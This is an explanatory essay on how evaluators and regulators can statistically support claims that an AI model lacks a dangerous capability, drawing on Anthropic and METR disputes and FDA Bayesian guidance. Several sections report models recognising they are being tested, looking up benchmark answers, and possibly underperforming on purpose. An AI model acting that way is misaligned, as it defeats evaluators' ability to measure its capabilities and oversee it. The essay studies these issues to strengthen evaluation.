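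Extra elicitation effort doesn't always improve results. McFadyen and colleagues nearly doubled the usual maximum budget on SWE-Bench Pro, a software benchmark, and gained 0.3 percentage points. METR (2026) compared its own general-purpose *scaffolds*, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work, with the specialised coding products Claude Code and Codex. Neither product performed significantly better. A developer could reasonably argue that e is close to one on tasks where several serious attempts at better elicitation have failed to raise the score.

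It would need to make that argument again for each model. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested five models with three scaffolds on general-assistant tasks. At the harder level, the choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy by 28 points but GPT-5.5's by only six. The 28-point figure excludes runs spoiled by a software fault, and counting those runs as failures reduces it to 14. The simplest scaffold also had different tools. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold, but the results didn't support this. AISI found that newer models gain more from a larger budget, so a gap measured on last year's model may be too small for this year's.

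### Changes after release

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can retest it when someone invents a better scaffold. If the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, anyone can fine-tune a copy and the developer can't withdraw the weights.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to close this gap before OpenAI released its gpt-oss model. They used reinforcement learning to make the model as capable as possible at biology, by training it with web browsing, and at hacking, by training it on hacking exercises. It still did worse than OpenAI's o3, which was below the company's "High" capability threshold. This is much better evidence that the model lacks a capability than a test of the unmodified model would be. But it covers only the training methods that OpenAI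 had in 2025, and people will be able to apply later methods to the same weights.

### Proxy tasks

Evaluators usually test a stand-in that may be easier or harder than the dangerous task. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5% to over 17%. Hong and colleagues found no significant gain in completing the core tasks of their laboratory trial, and they suggest that benchmarks written by experts may overstate how much models help novices. A stand-in that is too easy will make some harmless models look dangerous, but failure on it is stronger evidence that a model lacks the capability.

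A proxy that is too hard has the opposite effect. Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete "Cooling Tower", AISI's simulated attack on industrial equipment. AISI cautions that this doesn't necessarily show weakness at industrial attacks, because the model got stuck earlier, on ordinary IT systems. A user who could handle those systems alone might get further with the model's help.

A clean result on one set of prompts gives a bound for a different set only if we assume the two are related. Kaur compared two popular safety benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found the benchmark prompts more than three times as similar to each other as to the queries. The comparison covers only ordinary users, so the benchmarks could still resemble what attackers type. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to check them against.

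In the running example, the law names the simulated network, so the legislators who chose this proxy, rather than the developer, have to defend it.

### Models that recognise a test

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models transcripts of tests and of real use and asked which were which. They scored each model by roughly how often it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 50%, and the models scored between 76% and 89%. Among each company's models, the newest scored highest.

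A model that recognises a test may not act on that recognition. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work in which models' remarks that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour. It also reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. Recognition threatens tests of propensities more directly than it threatens tests of capabilities, but it can also inflate a capability score. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) notes that when a model recognises a benchmark and looks up the answers, the score no longer measures the intended skill.

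A model might also do badly on purpose. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic raises this possibility in its 2026 risk report. If a model did this, all 60 failures would have the same cause, and a longer test would add no evidence that it lacks the capability.

### What counts as one trial

Companies also hire *red teams*, people who attack a model to find its weaknesses. When an expert adapts each prompt to the model's last reply, the whole campaign counts as one trial, because a single oversight, such as missing the approach that works, can make every prompt fail.

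Kaur counts a new trial only when the testers start again with a different operator or random seed and carry nothing over. Ten failed campaigns of 100 prompts each give a 95% upper bound of 26% on the chance that a campaign succeeds. Treating each of the 1,000 prompts as a trial would give a bound of 0.3%, which looks far more reassuring but has no basis.

The same problem arises in the running example if the evaluators adjust their prompts or tools after some of the failures. They should finish improving the set-up and freeze it before they begin the 60 attempts.

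### The frequentist response: a positive control

A *positive control* is a reference model known to have the capability. Evaluators run it through the same test, and the *detection rate* is how often the test finds the capability.

Suppose heavier testing shows that a reference model can take over the simulated network in 20% of attempts. In the developer's set-up it succeeds in 12 of 120, or 10%, so the set-up seems to bring out half of what the model can do. But the control has sampling error too. The 95% lower bound on 12 successes in 120 is 5.9%. Using that bound would lower e to 29% and raise the new model's upper bound to about 17%. Because either bound could be wrong, the evaluators can claim only 90% confidence in the combined figure.

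Controls are especially valuable for red-teaming. Kaur imagines a campaign with a 90% detection rate, so two in a row would fail against a capable model only 1% of the time. But if evaluators measured that rate by running ten campaigns against a reference model, and nine succeeded, the lower bound on the detection rate would be 61%. At that rate, they would need four failed campaigns to keep the chance of falsely certifying a capable model below 5%. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report the detection rate.

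The method assumes that the new model responds to elicitation as the reference did. This may not hold, since Starace's results show that a multi-agent scaffold beat the simplest one at the harder level for Claude models but not for Google's or OpenAI's. The detection rate will also be too high if the new model is better at recognising tests and changes its behaviour. The reference model's 20% comes from the best elicitation anyone has tried on it, so the control can't reveal capability that all known methods fail to elicit.

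### The Bayesian response: a distribution on the gap

A Bayesian can treat e as unknown and give it a prior. With the uniform prior on the true success rate, 60 failures give a 95.6% probability of absence if e is one, 79% if it is a half and 54% if it is a quarter. An analyst who thought these three values equally likely would get 67%. This is lower than the simple average of 76% because failures are more likely when elicitation is weak, so the failures are also evidence of weak elicitation. An analyst who gave the three values prior probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5% would get 85%.

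Running more attempts in the same set-up can't resolve the analysts' disagreement, which is now about the quality of the test rather than the model's ability. This shift is probably an improvement, because there are records of how much scores rose in earlier tests when someone tried harder. But those records cover only the improvements people have found, mostly on tasks that models could already do sometimes.

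Even a small chance that elicitation failed completely can greatly lower the probability of absence. Under the trend prior, Beta(4, 36), 60 failures gave a 74% probability of absence. That figure falls to 54% if there is a 1% chance that some fault, such as a low token limit, makes success impossible, and to 23% if the chance is 10%. Under that prior, a working test would produce 60 failures only about 2% of the time, so a broken test becomes a good explanation for them. Running a positive control first would rule out many such faults, so a Bayesian has reason to want one too.

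### Can evaluations set upper bounds at all?

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that no principled method shows that elicitation has reached its best, and that further training, new scaffolds or new ways of interacting with a model could let it succeed where it used to fail. Their example is GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited 5% of a certain class of software flaws in one evaluation. With a new scaffold it exploited 71%, and 100% when it had several tries. The rise from 5% to 71% is about 14-fold, and a rise that large would turn the 4.87% bound into 69%.

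Redwood Research's essay defends upper bounds that rest on stated assumptions. The red team must be at least as capable as the people it represents, which is plausible if 100 full-time contractors represent lone terrorists. The deployment must also stay fixed, or the developer must keep the model secure and retest it as tools improve. A safety margin can allow for some remaining error, and developers can check their elicitation methods on models whose abilities they already know.

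The two positions partly agree. Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluations could in principle assess misuse if evaluators were better than attackers at drawing out dangerous abilities, although they think current evaluations fall short. Redwood Research accepts that no red team can match the entire machine-learning research community, as it would roughly have to once the weights are public. They disagree more sharply over AI systems that act on their own, since such a system might use abilities that no evaluator had found. The essay acknowledges that checks on known abilities can't rule this out.

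Barnett and Thiergart are right that 60 failures don't limit what a model could do under every possible method. But they go too far in saying that failing to elicit a capability is not, on its own, strong evidence that it is absent. The strength of that evidence depends on the detection rate, which evaluators can partly measure. A regulator could accept the narrower claim that the success rate is below 5% for an attacker with specified skills, tools and budget, using methods known on a given date. The EU's Code of Practice is already close to this. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the Code requires elicitation to be at least state of the art and to match the capabilities of potential misusers. The developer in the running example would then have to describe the attacker before starting the 60 attempts, and repeat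 them when such an attacker could get better tools or methods.

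## How have developers and outside reviewers argued that a capability was absent?

Developers have rarely published a claim of absence like the running example, which gives a number of attempts and a tolerated rate. They have mostly relied on their own judgement of a mix of tests, surveys and trends. One of the best-documented disputes is about a threshold, and no count of successes could settle it.

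### Precautions without a finding

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards against theft of the model and against its use in making weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model crossed the capability threshold for those safeguards. It had ruled this out for earlier models but said it could no longer do so. In July 2025, OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, as having "High" capability in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm.

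Both decisions counted the capability as present until the evidence excluded it, as a frequentist test of absence does. But neither company said what confidence level or probability it required to "rule out" the capability. In the running example, 60 failures are enough at 95% confidence but not at 99%, and enough for a 90% probability of absence under the uniform prior but not under the trend prior. Without a stated threshold, the public could learn what the companies would do but not how close the evidence had come to ruling out the capability.

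METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) records that Anthropic relied on internal evidence to conclude that Opus 4 had not reached its next threshold for autonomy. Anthropic also argued that the risk of sabotage by Opus 4 and its successor, Opus 4.1, was very low but not negligible, though it gave no figure for that risk.

### A survey of 16 people

In February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and any weaker Anthropic model posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. The worry is that AI systems that do research could produce dangerous new abilities faster than anyone can prepare for them.

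By then, Anthropic's models had reached the top scores on most of the company's tests of autonomous work. A test on which a model scores near 100% can't give a useful upper bound on its abilities. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the company's case therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff about how they used the model.

METR concluded in May that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. METR had also found in earlier research that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to surveys of this kind. It advised Anthropic to survey more people with finer-grained questions, and to report other evidence that would give earlier warning.

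The arithmetic supports the complaint about sample size. If all 16 people had said the model could not do a certain kind of work, and they were a random sample of similar staff, the 95% upper bound on the share of such staff who would disagree would be 17%. That bound would describe only opinions, and all 16 could be wrong for the same reason, such as never having given the model a long enough task.

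METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing response to a question as a negative one. The survey was small enough for this to affect the result. With 15 negative answers and one blank, the upper bound on the share of yes answers is 18% if the evaluator drops the blank and 26% if the missing person would have said yes. People who skip a question may also differ from those who answer it, since some may skip it because they couldn't honestly say no.

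METR still agreed with the conclusion. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed based only on the evidence in Anthropic's report. But after Opus 4.6 was released, METR's own evaluations indicated that the model could not do research and development in key fields, and no one had publicly reported that the model had automated any of them.

The absence of reports is evidence only if somebody would have reported success. Suppose that, if Opus 4.6 could automate a field, the public would have had an 80% chance of hearing about it by May. Hearing nothing then has a likelihood ratio of 0.2, which cuts the odds of the capability to a fifth. If the chance was only 20%, the ratio is 0.8, and the silence is very weak evidence. The higher figure is more plausible for a public model like Opus 4.6, which hundreds of thousands of outsiders could try, than for a model that only Anthropic's staff can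 use.

METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report, so it published two versions of its review and recommended that readers use the original. METR also objected that Anthropic had considered whether a model could fully automate research, when AI could greatly speed up AI research before that point. This objection turned out to matter more than the survey.

### How to report a zero

Mistakes like the miscounted blank are easy to make when a developer reports only that it saw no sign of a capability. "The model solved none of the six tasks" could mean one attempt at each task or ten. If all the attempts were independent, the 95% upper bound on the success rate would be 39% with one attempt per task and 4.9% with ten, so a reader can't calculate the bound without knowing the number of attempts.

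*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) is about attackers who wait until a system has passed its tests, but it also reports results without an attacker. In 20 such runs, an AI banking agent committed no security violations. Singh's later calculations used a violation rate of 16.8%, the upper limit of a two-sided 95% interval, which is more cautious than using zero.

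Some runs in Singh's experiments counted toward the planned number but produced no usable outcome. If three of the 60 attempts in the running example had crashed before the model could act, the developer would have 57 failures and an upper bound of 5.1%, so the claim would no longer pass. Recording the crashes as failures would bring the bound back to 4.87%.

### New thresholds in August

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, updated two capability thresholds, one for automated AI research and one for novel biological and chemical weapons. The weapons threshold had covered AI that could "significantly help" people trying to cause harm. It now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic said that its models might significantly help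 people trying to cause harm but did not meet the new threshold.

That claim of absence depends on the new wording. There can be good reasons to change a threshold, for instance if the old one was vague. But a reader comparing successive reports could think that the evidence of absence had held up when in fact the standard had changed. In the running example, raising the tolerated rate from 5% to 10% would cut the number of failures required from 59 to 29. The new rule would also allow one success in 60 attempts, which is too many under the original rule.

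For automated research, Anthropic claimed that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Claude was writing a large majority of the code that went into the company's products. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's clearest evaluations no longer registered gains in capability. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) says the company acknowledged growing uncertainty about the risks from autonomous AI.

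A factor of two matters because of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules on when to strengthen safeguards. The version in force since July 2026 has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the threshold has two conditions. First, Anthropic must observe or expect its models' capabilities improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research. Second, the increase must plausibly be due to AI automating that research, rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

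Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic plans to make its models harder to steal and to monitor all activity in its AI development before it crosses that threshold. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. "Not yet twice as fast" is therefore a claim of absence that has practical consequences, like the developer's claim in the running example.

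### A threshold for a rate of progress

In the running example, the evaluator counts successes and compares their rate with 5%. To test for dramatic acceleration, the evaluator instead has to measure how fast capabilities improved in two periods and divide one rate by the other, because acceleration isn't something a model does on a single attempt.

Suppose a company's models gained 10 points a year on a capability index at first and 19 points a year later. The acceleration is 1.9. If the earlier rate was really 12 points a year, the acceleration falls to 1.6. An error in the baseline therefore matters as much as an error in the recent measurements, and more testing of the newest model can't correct the baseline.

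METR examined both the August claim and Anthropic's acceleration more generally. Its staff worked with the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. thezvi quotes METR's list of what it could see, which included benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of computing power and algorithmic efficiency, staff surveys, and about 15 interviews. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive. METR did not test the unreleased models itself, and Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR did not ask to.

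METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". METR had read both the public version and a private version of the August report, and wrote that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", in a passage quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

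In May, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion but rejected the evidence for it. In November, it accepted the conclusion about risk but doubted that the capability was absent. These two judgments are compatible because a model can cross an early-warning threshold and still pose little risk.

### How fast was Anthropic speeding up?

METR separately estimated that Anthropic's scores on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At the central estimate, a year's progress at the new pace would have taken about 23 months at the old one.

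Brinsa notes that the published interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. The interval is also calculated under one assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. Other assumptions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. More benchmark questions would narrow the interval but would not show which assumption was right.

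The estimate also depends on which models are included. According to thezvi, Anthropic had published an estimate of about 1.7 in the documentation for one of its Haiku models, and adding more recent internal models raised it to about 1.9. About six weeks before METR's report, the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. A company speeding up by a factor of 1.7 could accurately describe this as "at least 1.5", which sounds like a warning, or "not yet 2", which sounds reassuring.

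METR's staff also formed an overall judgement from the index and everything else they had seen:

| Basis of the estimate | Central estimate | Range | What the range covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index scores, main analysis | 1.9 | 1.5 to 2.8 | Error in each model's score |
| Index scores, other assumptions | none | 1.1 to 2.9 | Assumptions about task difficulty |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 | 1.3 to 3 | Values that would not surprise METR |

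The judgement in the last row is for well-specified tasks in October 2026, compared with March 2024 to October 2025. Most, but not all, of the project's staff shared it. METR says it might be too high because the index concentrates on tasks whose answers are easy to check, and because Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate any later speed-up. It might also be too low, because some growth rates had risen further in recent months.

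The policy's second condition concerns the cause of the speed-up, which is harder to establish than the pace. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible. It thought other factors had played a large part in late 2025, and that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the increase. If the total speed-up is a factor of 1.9, AI's share alone would give a factor of about 1.7. But as Cotra describes the policy, it requires only that AI be a plausible cause, so this calculation doesn't show that the threshold can't be met.

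### Can staff estimates settle it?

Staff surveys appeared again in November, this time as evidence of acceleration. In informal Slack polls, where staff voted with emoji, Anthropic employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that this was double what they had said a few months earlier about Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the results as very loose evidence. This was consistent, since a survey too weak to show that a capability is absent shouldn't count for much as evidence that it is present.

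The 12 and the 1.9 are consistent with each other. Cotra explains why with a simple model in which capability grows through better algorithms and more training compute. If compute keeps growing at the same rate, algorithms must improve more than twice as fast to double the rate of capability growth. They would have to improve three times as fast if they used to supply half of the growth, and 2.5 times as fast if they supplied two thirds.

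To improve algorithms, researchers also need computing power for experiments. If work and computing power matter equally, tripling the pace of algorithmic progress with the same computing power requires nine times as much effective work. Cotra uses a range of two to three times the pace, which requires four to nine times as much effective work. She raises the estimate to about ten times because faster research uses up the easiest improvements sooner.

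A twofold speed-up is therefore compatible with staff reports of a factor of 12, but the calculation depends heavily on its assumptions. If researchers' work accounts for only a third of algorithmic progress, tripling the pace takes 27 times as much work. A regulator would need to settle how much progress a given amount of research work produces before using a survey answer to judge whether a model had crossed the threshold.

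### What "below" leaves out

Every range in the table includes two. The confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so a frequentist could reject neither the hypothesis that the speed-up is at least two nor the hypothesis that it is less than two. The index results don't settle whether the speed-up reaches two, so the conclusion depends on which side has the burden of proof. Under the standard that Anthropic applied to Opus 4 in 2025, failing to rule out the capability was enough to bring in the safeguards.

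With some extra assumptions, a Bayesian can estimate the probability that the true value is above two. If an analyst treats 1.9 as the median of a probability distribution and takes its upper spread from the confidence interval, that probability is about 40%. The analyst could accurately write that the best estimate is "below two", but so could a colleague who put the probability at only 1%, and a reader couldn't tell the two cases apart from that phrase.

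With a 60% probability that the capability is absent, there is still a 40% chance that it is present. Treating it as absent therefore has the lower expected loss only if missing a real crossing of the threshold is less than 1.5 times as bad as strengthening safeguards unnecessarily. If missing one is ten times as bad, the company needs a 91% probability of absence. With the same spread, its central estimate would then have to be about 1.5, well below the threshold.

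These figures use METR's estimate for October, so they don't show that Anthropic's August statement was wrong about its July models. But they show that "below" conveys little when the estimate is close to the threshold. Anthropic could have published a range or a probability with little loss of secrecy, because a single figure for overall acceleration doesn't reveal how the company achieved it.

A claim about a rate of progress can also go out of date quickly. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models, one in July, one in August to September, and one in September to October. By the time METR published its review of the July claim, Anthropic had completed at least two newer models.

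### The redactions and Anthropic's reply

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact anything in it that was not already public. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material. The redactions covered much of the reasoning about why progress had sped up, so an outsider can argue about the index but has little evidence for assessing the 80% attributed to AI. METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement much more than was ideal.

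Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied on the day of publication in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. He said Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis, including where it stood against its policy.

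That defence is reasonable for the methods that produced the speed-up. It is weaker for the company's uncertainty about whether it had crossed its own threshold, because knowing about it wouldn't help competitors train a better model.

Critics also worried about who controlled the process. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that some questioned whether METR could act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. KSL notes that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free access to their models. One sceptic of a rapid AI take-off wrote that the report "is missing too much". The Next Web found that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, had not used its power to demand an outside audit of the August report.

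In the same week as METR's report, Anthropic's filing for a stock-market listing said that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. This wording conveyed the uncertainty better than "not yet" had in August, perhaps because a company selling shares has a legal incentive to disclose unwelcome possibilities. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, thought that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

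## How does the US drug regulator check a prior?

Anthropic and METR argued about a threshold without first settling how strong the evidence had to be. American drug companies that want to use a prior have to settle this before the trial starts. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether they may sell a drug, published *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* in January 2026. It is probably the most detailed official guidance on priors.

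The FDA had accepted Bayesian trials of medical devices much earlier. It drafted its device guidance in 2006 and issued the final version in February 2010. Supporters of Bayesian methods think the drug guidance is overdue. According to Undark's *Why the FDA Is Embracing Old Math for New Drugs* (2026), they attribute the delay at first to feuds between statisticians and later to a shortage of people trained in the methods.

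The drug guidance was still a draft in June 2026, according to *FDA's Draft Guidance On Bayesian Methods* (Clinical Leader, 2026). Even a final version would only make recommendations, but a company has good reason to follow them because the same agency will judge its application.

### What the company fixes in advance

Before the trial, the company writes down its prior, its data sources and its success criterion. The criterion usually has the form

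Pr(d > a) > c,

where d is the size of the treatment's effect, a is the smallest effect that counts as a benefit, and c is the probability the company must reach. The developer in the running example would write Pr(p < 5%) > 95%. The FDA doesn't fix c for every trial. If the posterior probability that a drug works is 98%, there is a 2% chance that it doesn't, and the company and the agency have to decide whether 2% is small enough for that disease.

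The rules on data sources aim to stop companies from picking favourable studies. A company sets its criteria for including studies before it starts searching. It then describes every source it used, lists and explains any it left out, and includes evidence that the drug may not work. The FDA says that choosing the method of borrowing from earlier trials before seeing their results can also help. It prefers data on individual patients to published averages.

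An AI developer following the same rules would have to list every earlier model it had tested on the simulated network, including unreleased ones, and give the regulator a log of each attempt. The developer could still argue that one predecessor was a better guide than another, but the regulator would know about both.

### How much to borrow

Using outside data in a prior is called *borrowing*. One of the FDA's examples is Rebyota, a treatment made from donated gut bacteria that prevents repeat infections with *C. difficile*. In the main analysis of its final trial, the company borrowed data from an earlier, smaller trial of the same product. The FDA approved Rebyota in 2022. The guidance includes no figures for either trial.

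The FDA wants a strong justification for borrowing outside data, including whether the company could manage without it. Most proposals involve children or rare diseases, where there are few patients to recruit. Even then, the company usually has to discount the outside data. If a trial in children counted adult results at full weight, those results alone would often meet the success criterion, whatever the children's results.

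Discounting is *static* if the weight of the old data is fixed in advance, and *dynamic* if that weight falls when the new results disagree with the old ones. The power prior is static in its basic form, while mixture priors and hierarchical models are dynamic.

The company also reports the prior's *effective sample size*, the number of patients whose data would carry as much information as the prior. In the running example, after the developer adds its 60 attempts, the trend prior accounts for 40% of the total sample size and the optimistic prior for more than 60%. The FDA sets no maximum, so a reviewer can use this figure to see how much the prior matters, but not to determine whether it matters too much.

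### When the prior and the results disagree

*Prior-data conflict* occurs when the results would be surprising if the prior were right. Suppose the developer uses the optimistic prior and the model takes over the network in six of 60 attempts. Under that prior, six or more successes would happen in only about one in 400 tests. The posterior probability that the capability is absent is still 69%, although the model succeeded at twice the tolerated rate. With the uniform prior, it would be 3%.

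A mixture that puts half its weight on each of these priors gives 9% after six successes and 99.9% after none.

The FDA asks companies to simulate, before the trial, cases where the results conflict with the prior, over a wide range of true effects including no effect. After the trial, the companies report how far the results disagreed with the prior and what the answer would have been with more or less borrowing.

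In a capability test, 60 failures also conflict with the trend prior, but weak elicitation could have caused the failures. Even if it did, a method that automatically discounted the trend prior would raise the probability that the capability is absent. An AI regulator would therefore want a positive control before it let a clean result override an unfavourable prior.

### The simulations

The company also simulates the whole trial many times to find its *operating characteristics*, meaning how often the decision rule errs in each direction under stated conditions. The FDA allows two approaches.

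Under the first, the company chooses c so that a drug with no effect passes the trial at most 2.5% of the time. Passing such a drug is a *type I error*, which corresponds to false certification in the running example. The agency recommends this calibration mainly for trials with noninformative priors and for complicated designs that change as results come in. The *Guide to the draft FDA Bayesian guidance 2026* from Berry Consultants, a firm that designs Bayesian trials, says most Bayesian trials at the FDA so far have met the usual error limit this way.

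The company can use the second approach if it and the agency agree that the trial doesn't need this calibration. Most trials with informative priors would use this approach. The company then reports the trial's *Bayesian power*, which is the chance of meeting the success criterion averaged over a prior, and the probability that a positive conclusion is correct. It calculates both by simulating trials with true effects drawn from a *design prior*, which can differ from the *analysis prior* that the company will use on the real data.

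The distinction makes a large difference in the running example. The table is based on 60 attempts, with a certificate issued whenever the posterior probability that the capability is absent is at least 95%.

| Analysis prior | Design prior | Chance of a certificate | Share of certificates that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Uniform | 1.6% | 95.6% |
| Uniform | Trend | 2.2% | 74% |
| Optimistic | Optimistic | 98% | 99.7% |
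| Optimistic | Trend | 27% | 38% |

The optimistic prior looks excellent when the developer simulates models from that same prior. If models' true success rates follow the trend prior instead, 62% of the certificates are false. The FDA tells companies to include pessimistic design priors, and an AI regulator would probably benefit most from copying this part of the guidance. It requires agreement only on the range of priors under which the rule should work, not on which prior is right.

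Companies also file the simulation code, the scenarios they chose in advance, and a comparison with simpler designs, so the agency's staff can check the figures.

### What the comments said

The drug industry welcomed the draft but found it demanding. Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *Industry asks FDA to affirm Bayesian methods guidance applies broadly to drugs* that the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, a trade group, asked the agency to clarify when it expects calibration and when calibration is optional. Another trade group, PhRMA, warned that the paperwork could discourage companies from using noninformative priors, which need less justification. The Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy noted that companies can't always provide raw data or complete datasets.

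Other critics thought the draft was too permissive. In the medical journal *JAMA*, the statisticians Evans, Fleming, Janes and Dodd warned of a "loss of objectivity" from priors specific to one company or investigator, and of reliance on assumptions nobody can check. Gelman, a Bayesian statistician, quotes them in *Why and how to do Bayes for clinical trials* (2026) and accepts that a bad prior can produce a bad posterior. He recommends being open about every assumption and comparing the result with the non-Bayesian one.

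A reader replied to Gelman that a company choosing its own prior has a conflict of interest, and that the regulator's staff should be able to tell it which prior to use. Gelman answered that companies already choose the statistical model of the data and the effect size they plan for, and that they can choose the prior too if they have to justify it. His answer seems right for drugs, where the agency can refuse a weak justification. Letting companies choose the prior would work less well for AI under a law that only required developers to publish their methods.

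### Do error limits cancel the prior?

The strongest objection to combining a Bayesian rule with a frequentist error limit is that the limit removes the reason for having a prior. *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials* (Kopp-Schneider, Calderazzo and Wiesenfarth, 2019) proves this for many common designs, including tests that count successes in a fixed number of attempts.

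One example is a cancer drug tested on 40 children. The drug is of no interest if only 20% respond, and a conventional test with a 5% limit on type I error needs at least 13 responses. In an earlier trial, 12 of 40 adults responded. If the company gives the adult data half weight and requires a 95% posterior probability, 12 responses among the children are enough. If 40% of children truly respond, this lower cut-off raises the chance of success from 87% to 93%. But it raises the type I error rate from 4.3% to 8.8%. To get the error rate back under 5%, the company has to raise the required probability to 97%, which returns the cut-off to 13.

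Dynamic discounting has the same problem. One version lowers the cut-off to 11, and again the company has to raise the required probability until the cut-off is back at 13. The old data are fixed when the new trial begins, so a prior can only change which new results count as a success. For tests like this one, the conventional cut-off already gives the highest power that the error limit allows.

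The same thing happens in the running example. With the optimistic prior and a 95% requirement, the developer can pass with three successes, which is far too lenient. To keep false certification below 5%, the regulator has to raise the requirement to, say, 99.9%, and then the developer passes only with 60 straight failures. With the trend prior, a requirement of 70% has the same effect. Once the regulator calibrates each requirement this way, all three priors give the frequentist rule. At the FDA's usual 2.5% limit, no prior could make the claim pass, because the developer would need 72 straight failures.

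A limit on false positives does not always cancel a prior's effect. *How to optimize dynamic borrowing in basket trials* (2026) points out that a trial of one drug on several diseases has no single best test, so borrowing information between the diseases can add some power even under a strict limit. A developer testing one model on several networks might gain in a similar way. A prior that works against the developer also keeps its effect, provided that the regulator treats the limit as a maximum. The trend prior, for example, requires 114 straight failures, which lowers the false certification rate to 0.3%, well within the limit.

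Defenders of borrowing reply that a limit on type I error is the wrong standard when good prior information exists. Kopp-Schneider and colleagues themselves conclude that researchers in such cases should give up strict control of type I error and instead ask whether they trust the prior. Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek, in *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials*, add that the type I error rate assumes the drug has no effect, an assumption that earlier trials may have made implausible. *Is control of type I error rate needed* (2023) proposes controlling the probability that a positive conclusion is false.

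Researchers face this choice in real trials. *Bayesian methods*, a paper on sepsis, defends a planned analysis that borrows from an earlier trial of the same treatment. It concedes that the analysis has a higher type I error rate and that the prior would bring no advantage if strict control of that rate were the main concern. In *Principled type I error rate inflation in two-arm clinical trial designs*, Calderazzo, Wiesenfarth and colleagues (2025) propose a compromise in which the permitted rise in the error rate depends on how far the new results conflict with the old.

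The reply is convincing when the prior comes from good trials of the same drug. It is much weaker when the prior favours an AI developer, because that prior is usually based on a forecast about a different model.

### How far the guidance carries over to AI

AI models are more like medical devices than drugs, because developers replace their models every few months, while a drug is the same substance in early and late trials. *Using Bayesian statistics in confirmatory clinical trials in the regulatory setting* notes that results can vary substantially from one generation of a device to the next, which makes it hard to show that earlier studies are similar enough to borrow from. A favourable prior about an AI model can go out of date even faster, because developers intend each model to be more capable than the last.

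Agreeing on a prior also takes time, which the FDA advises companies to allow for. A developer with frequent releases would have to repeat the process for each model. A regulator could reduce the delay by approving a method for constructing priors and applying it to each new model.

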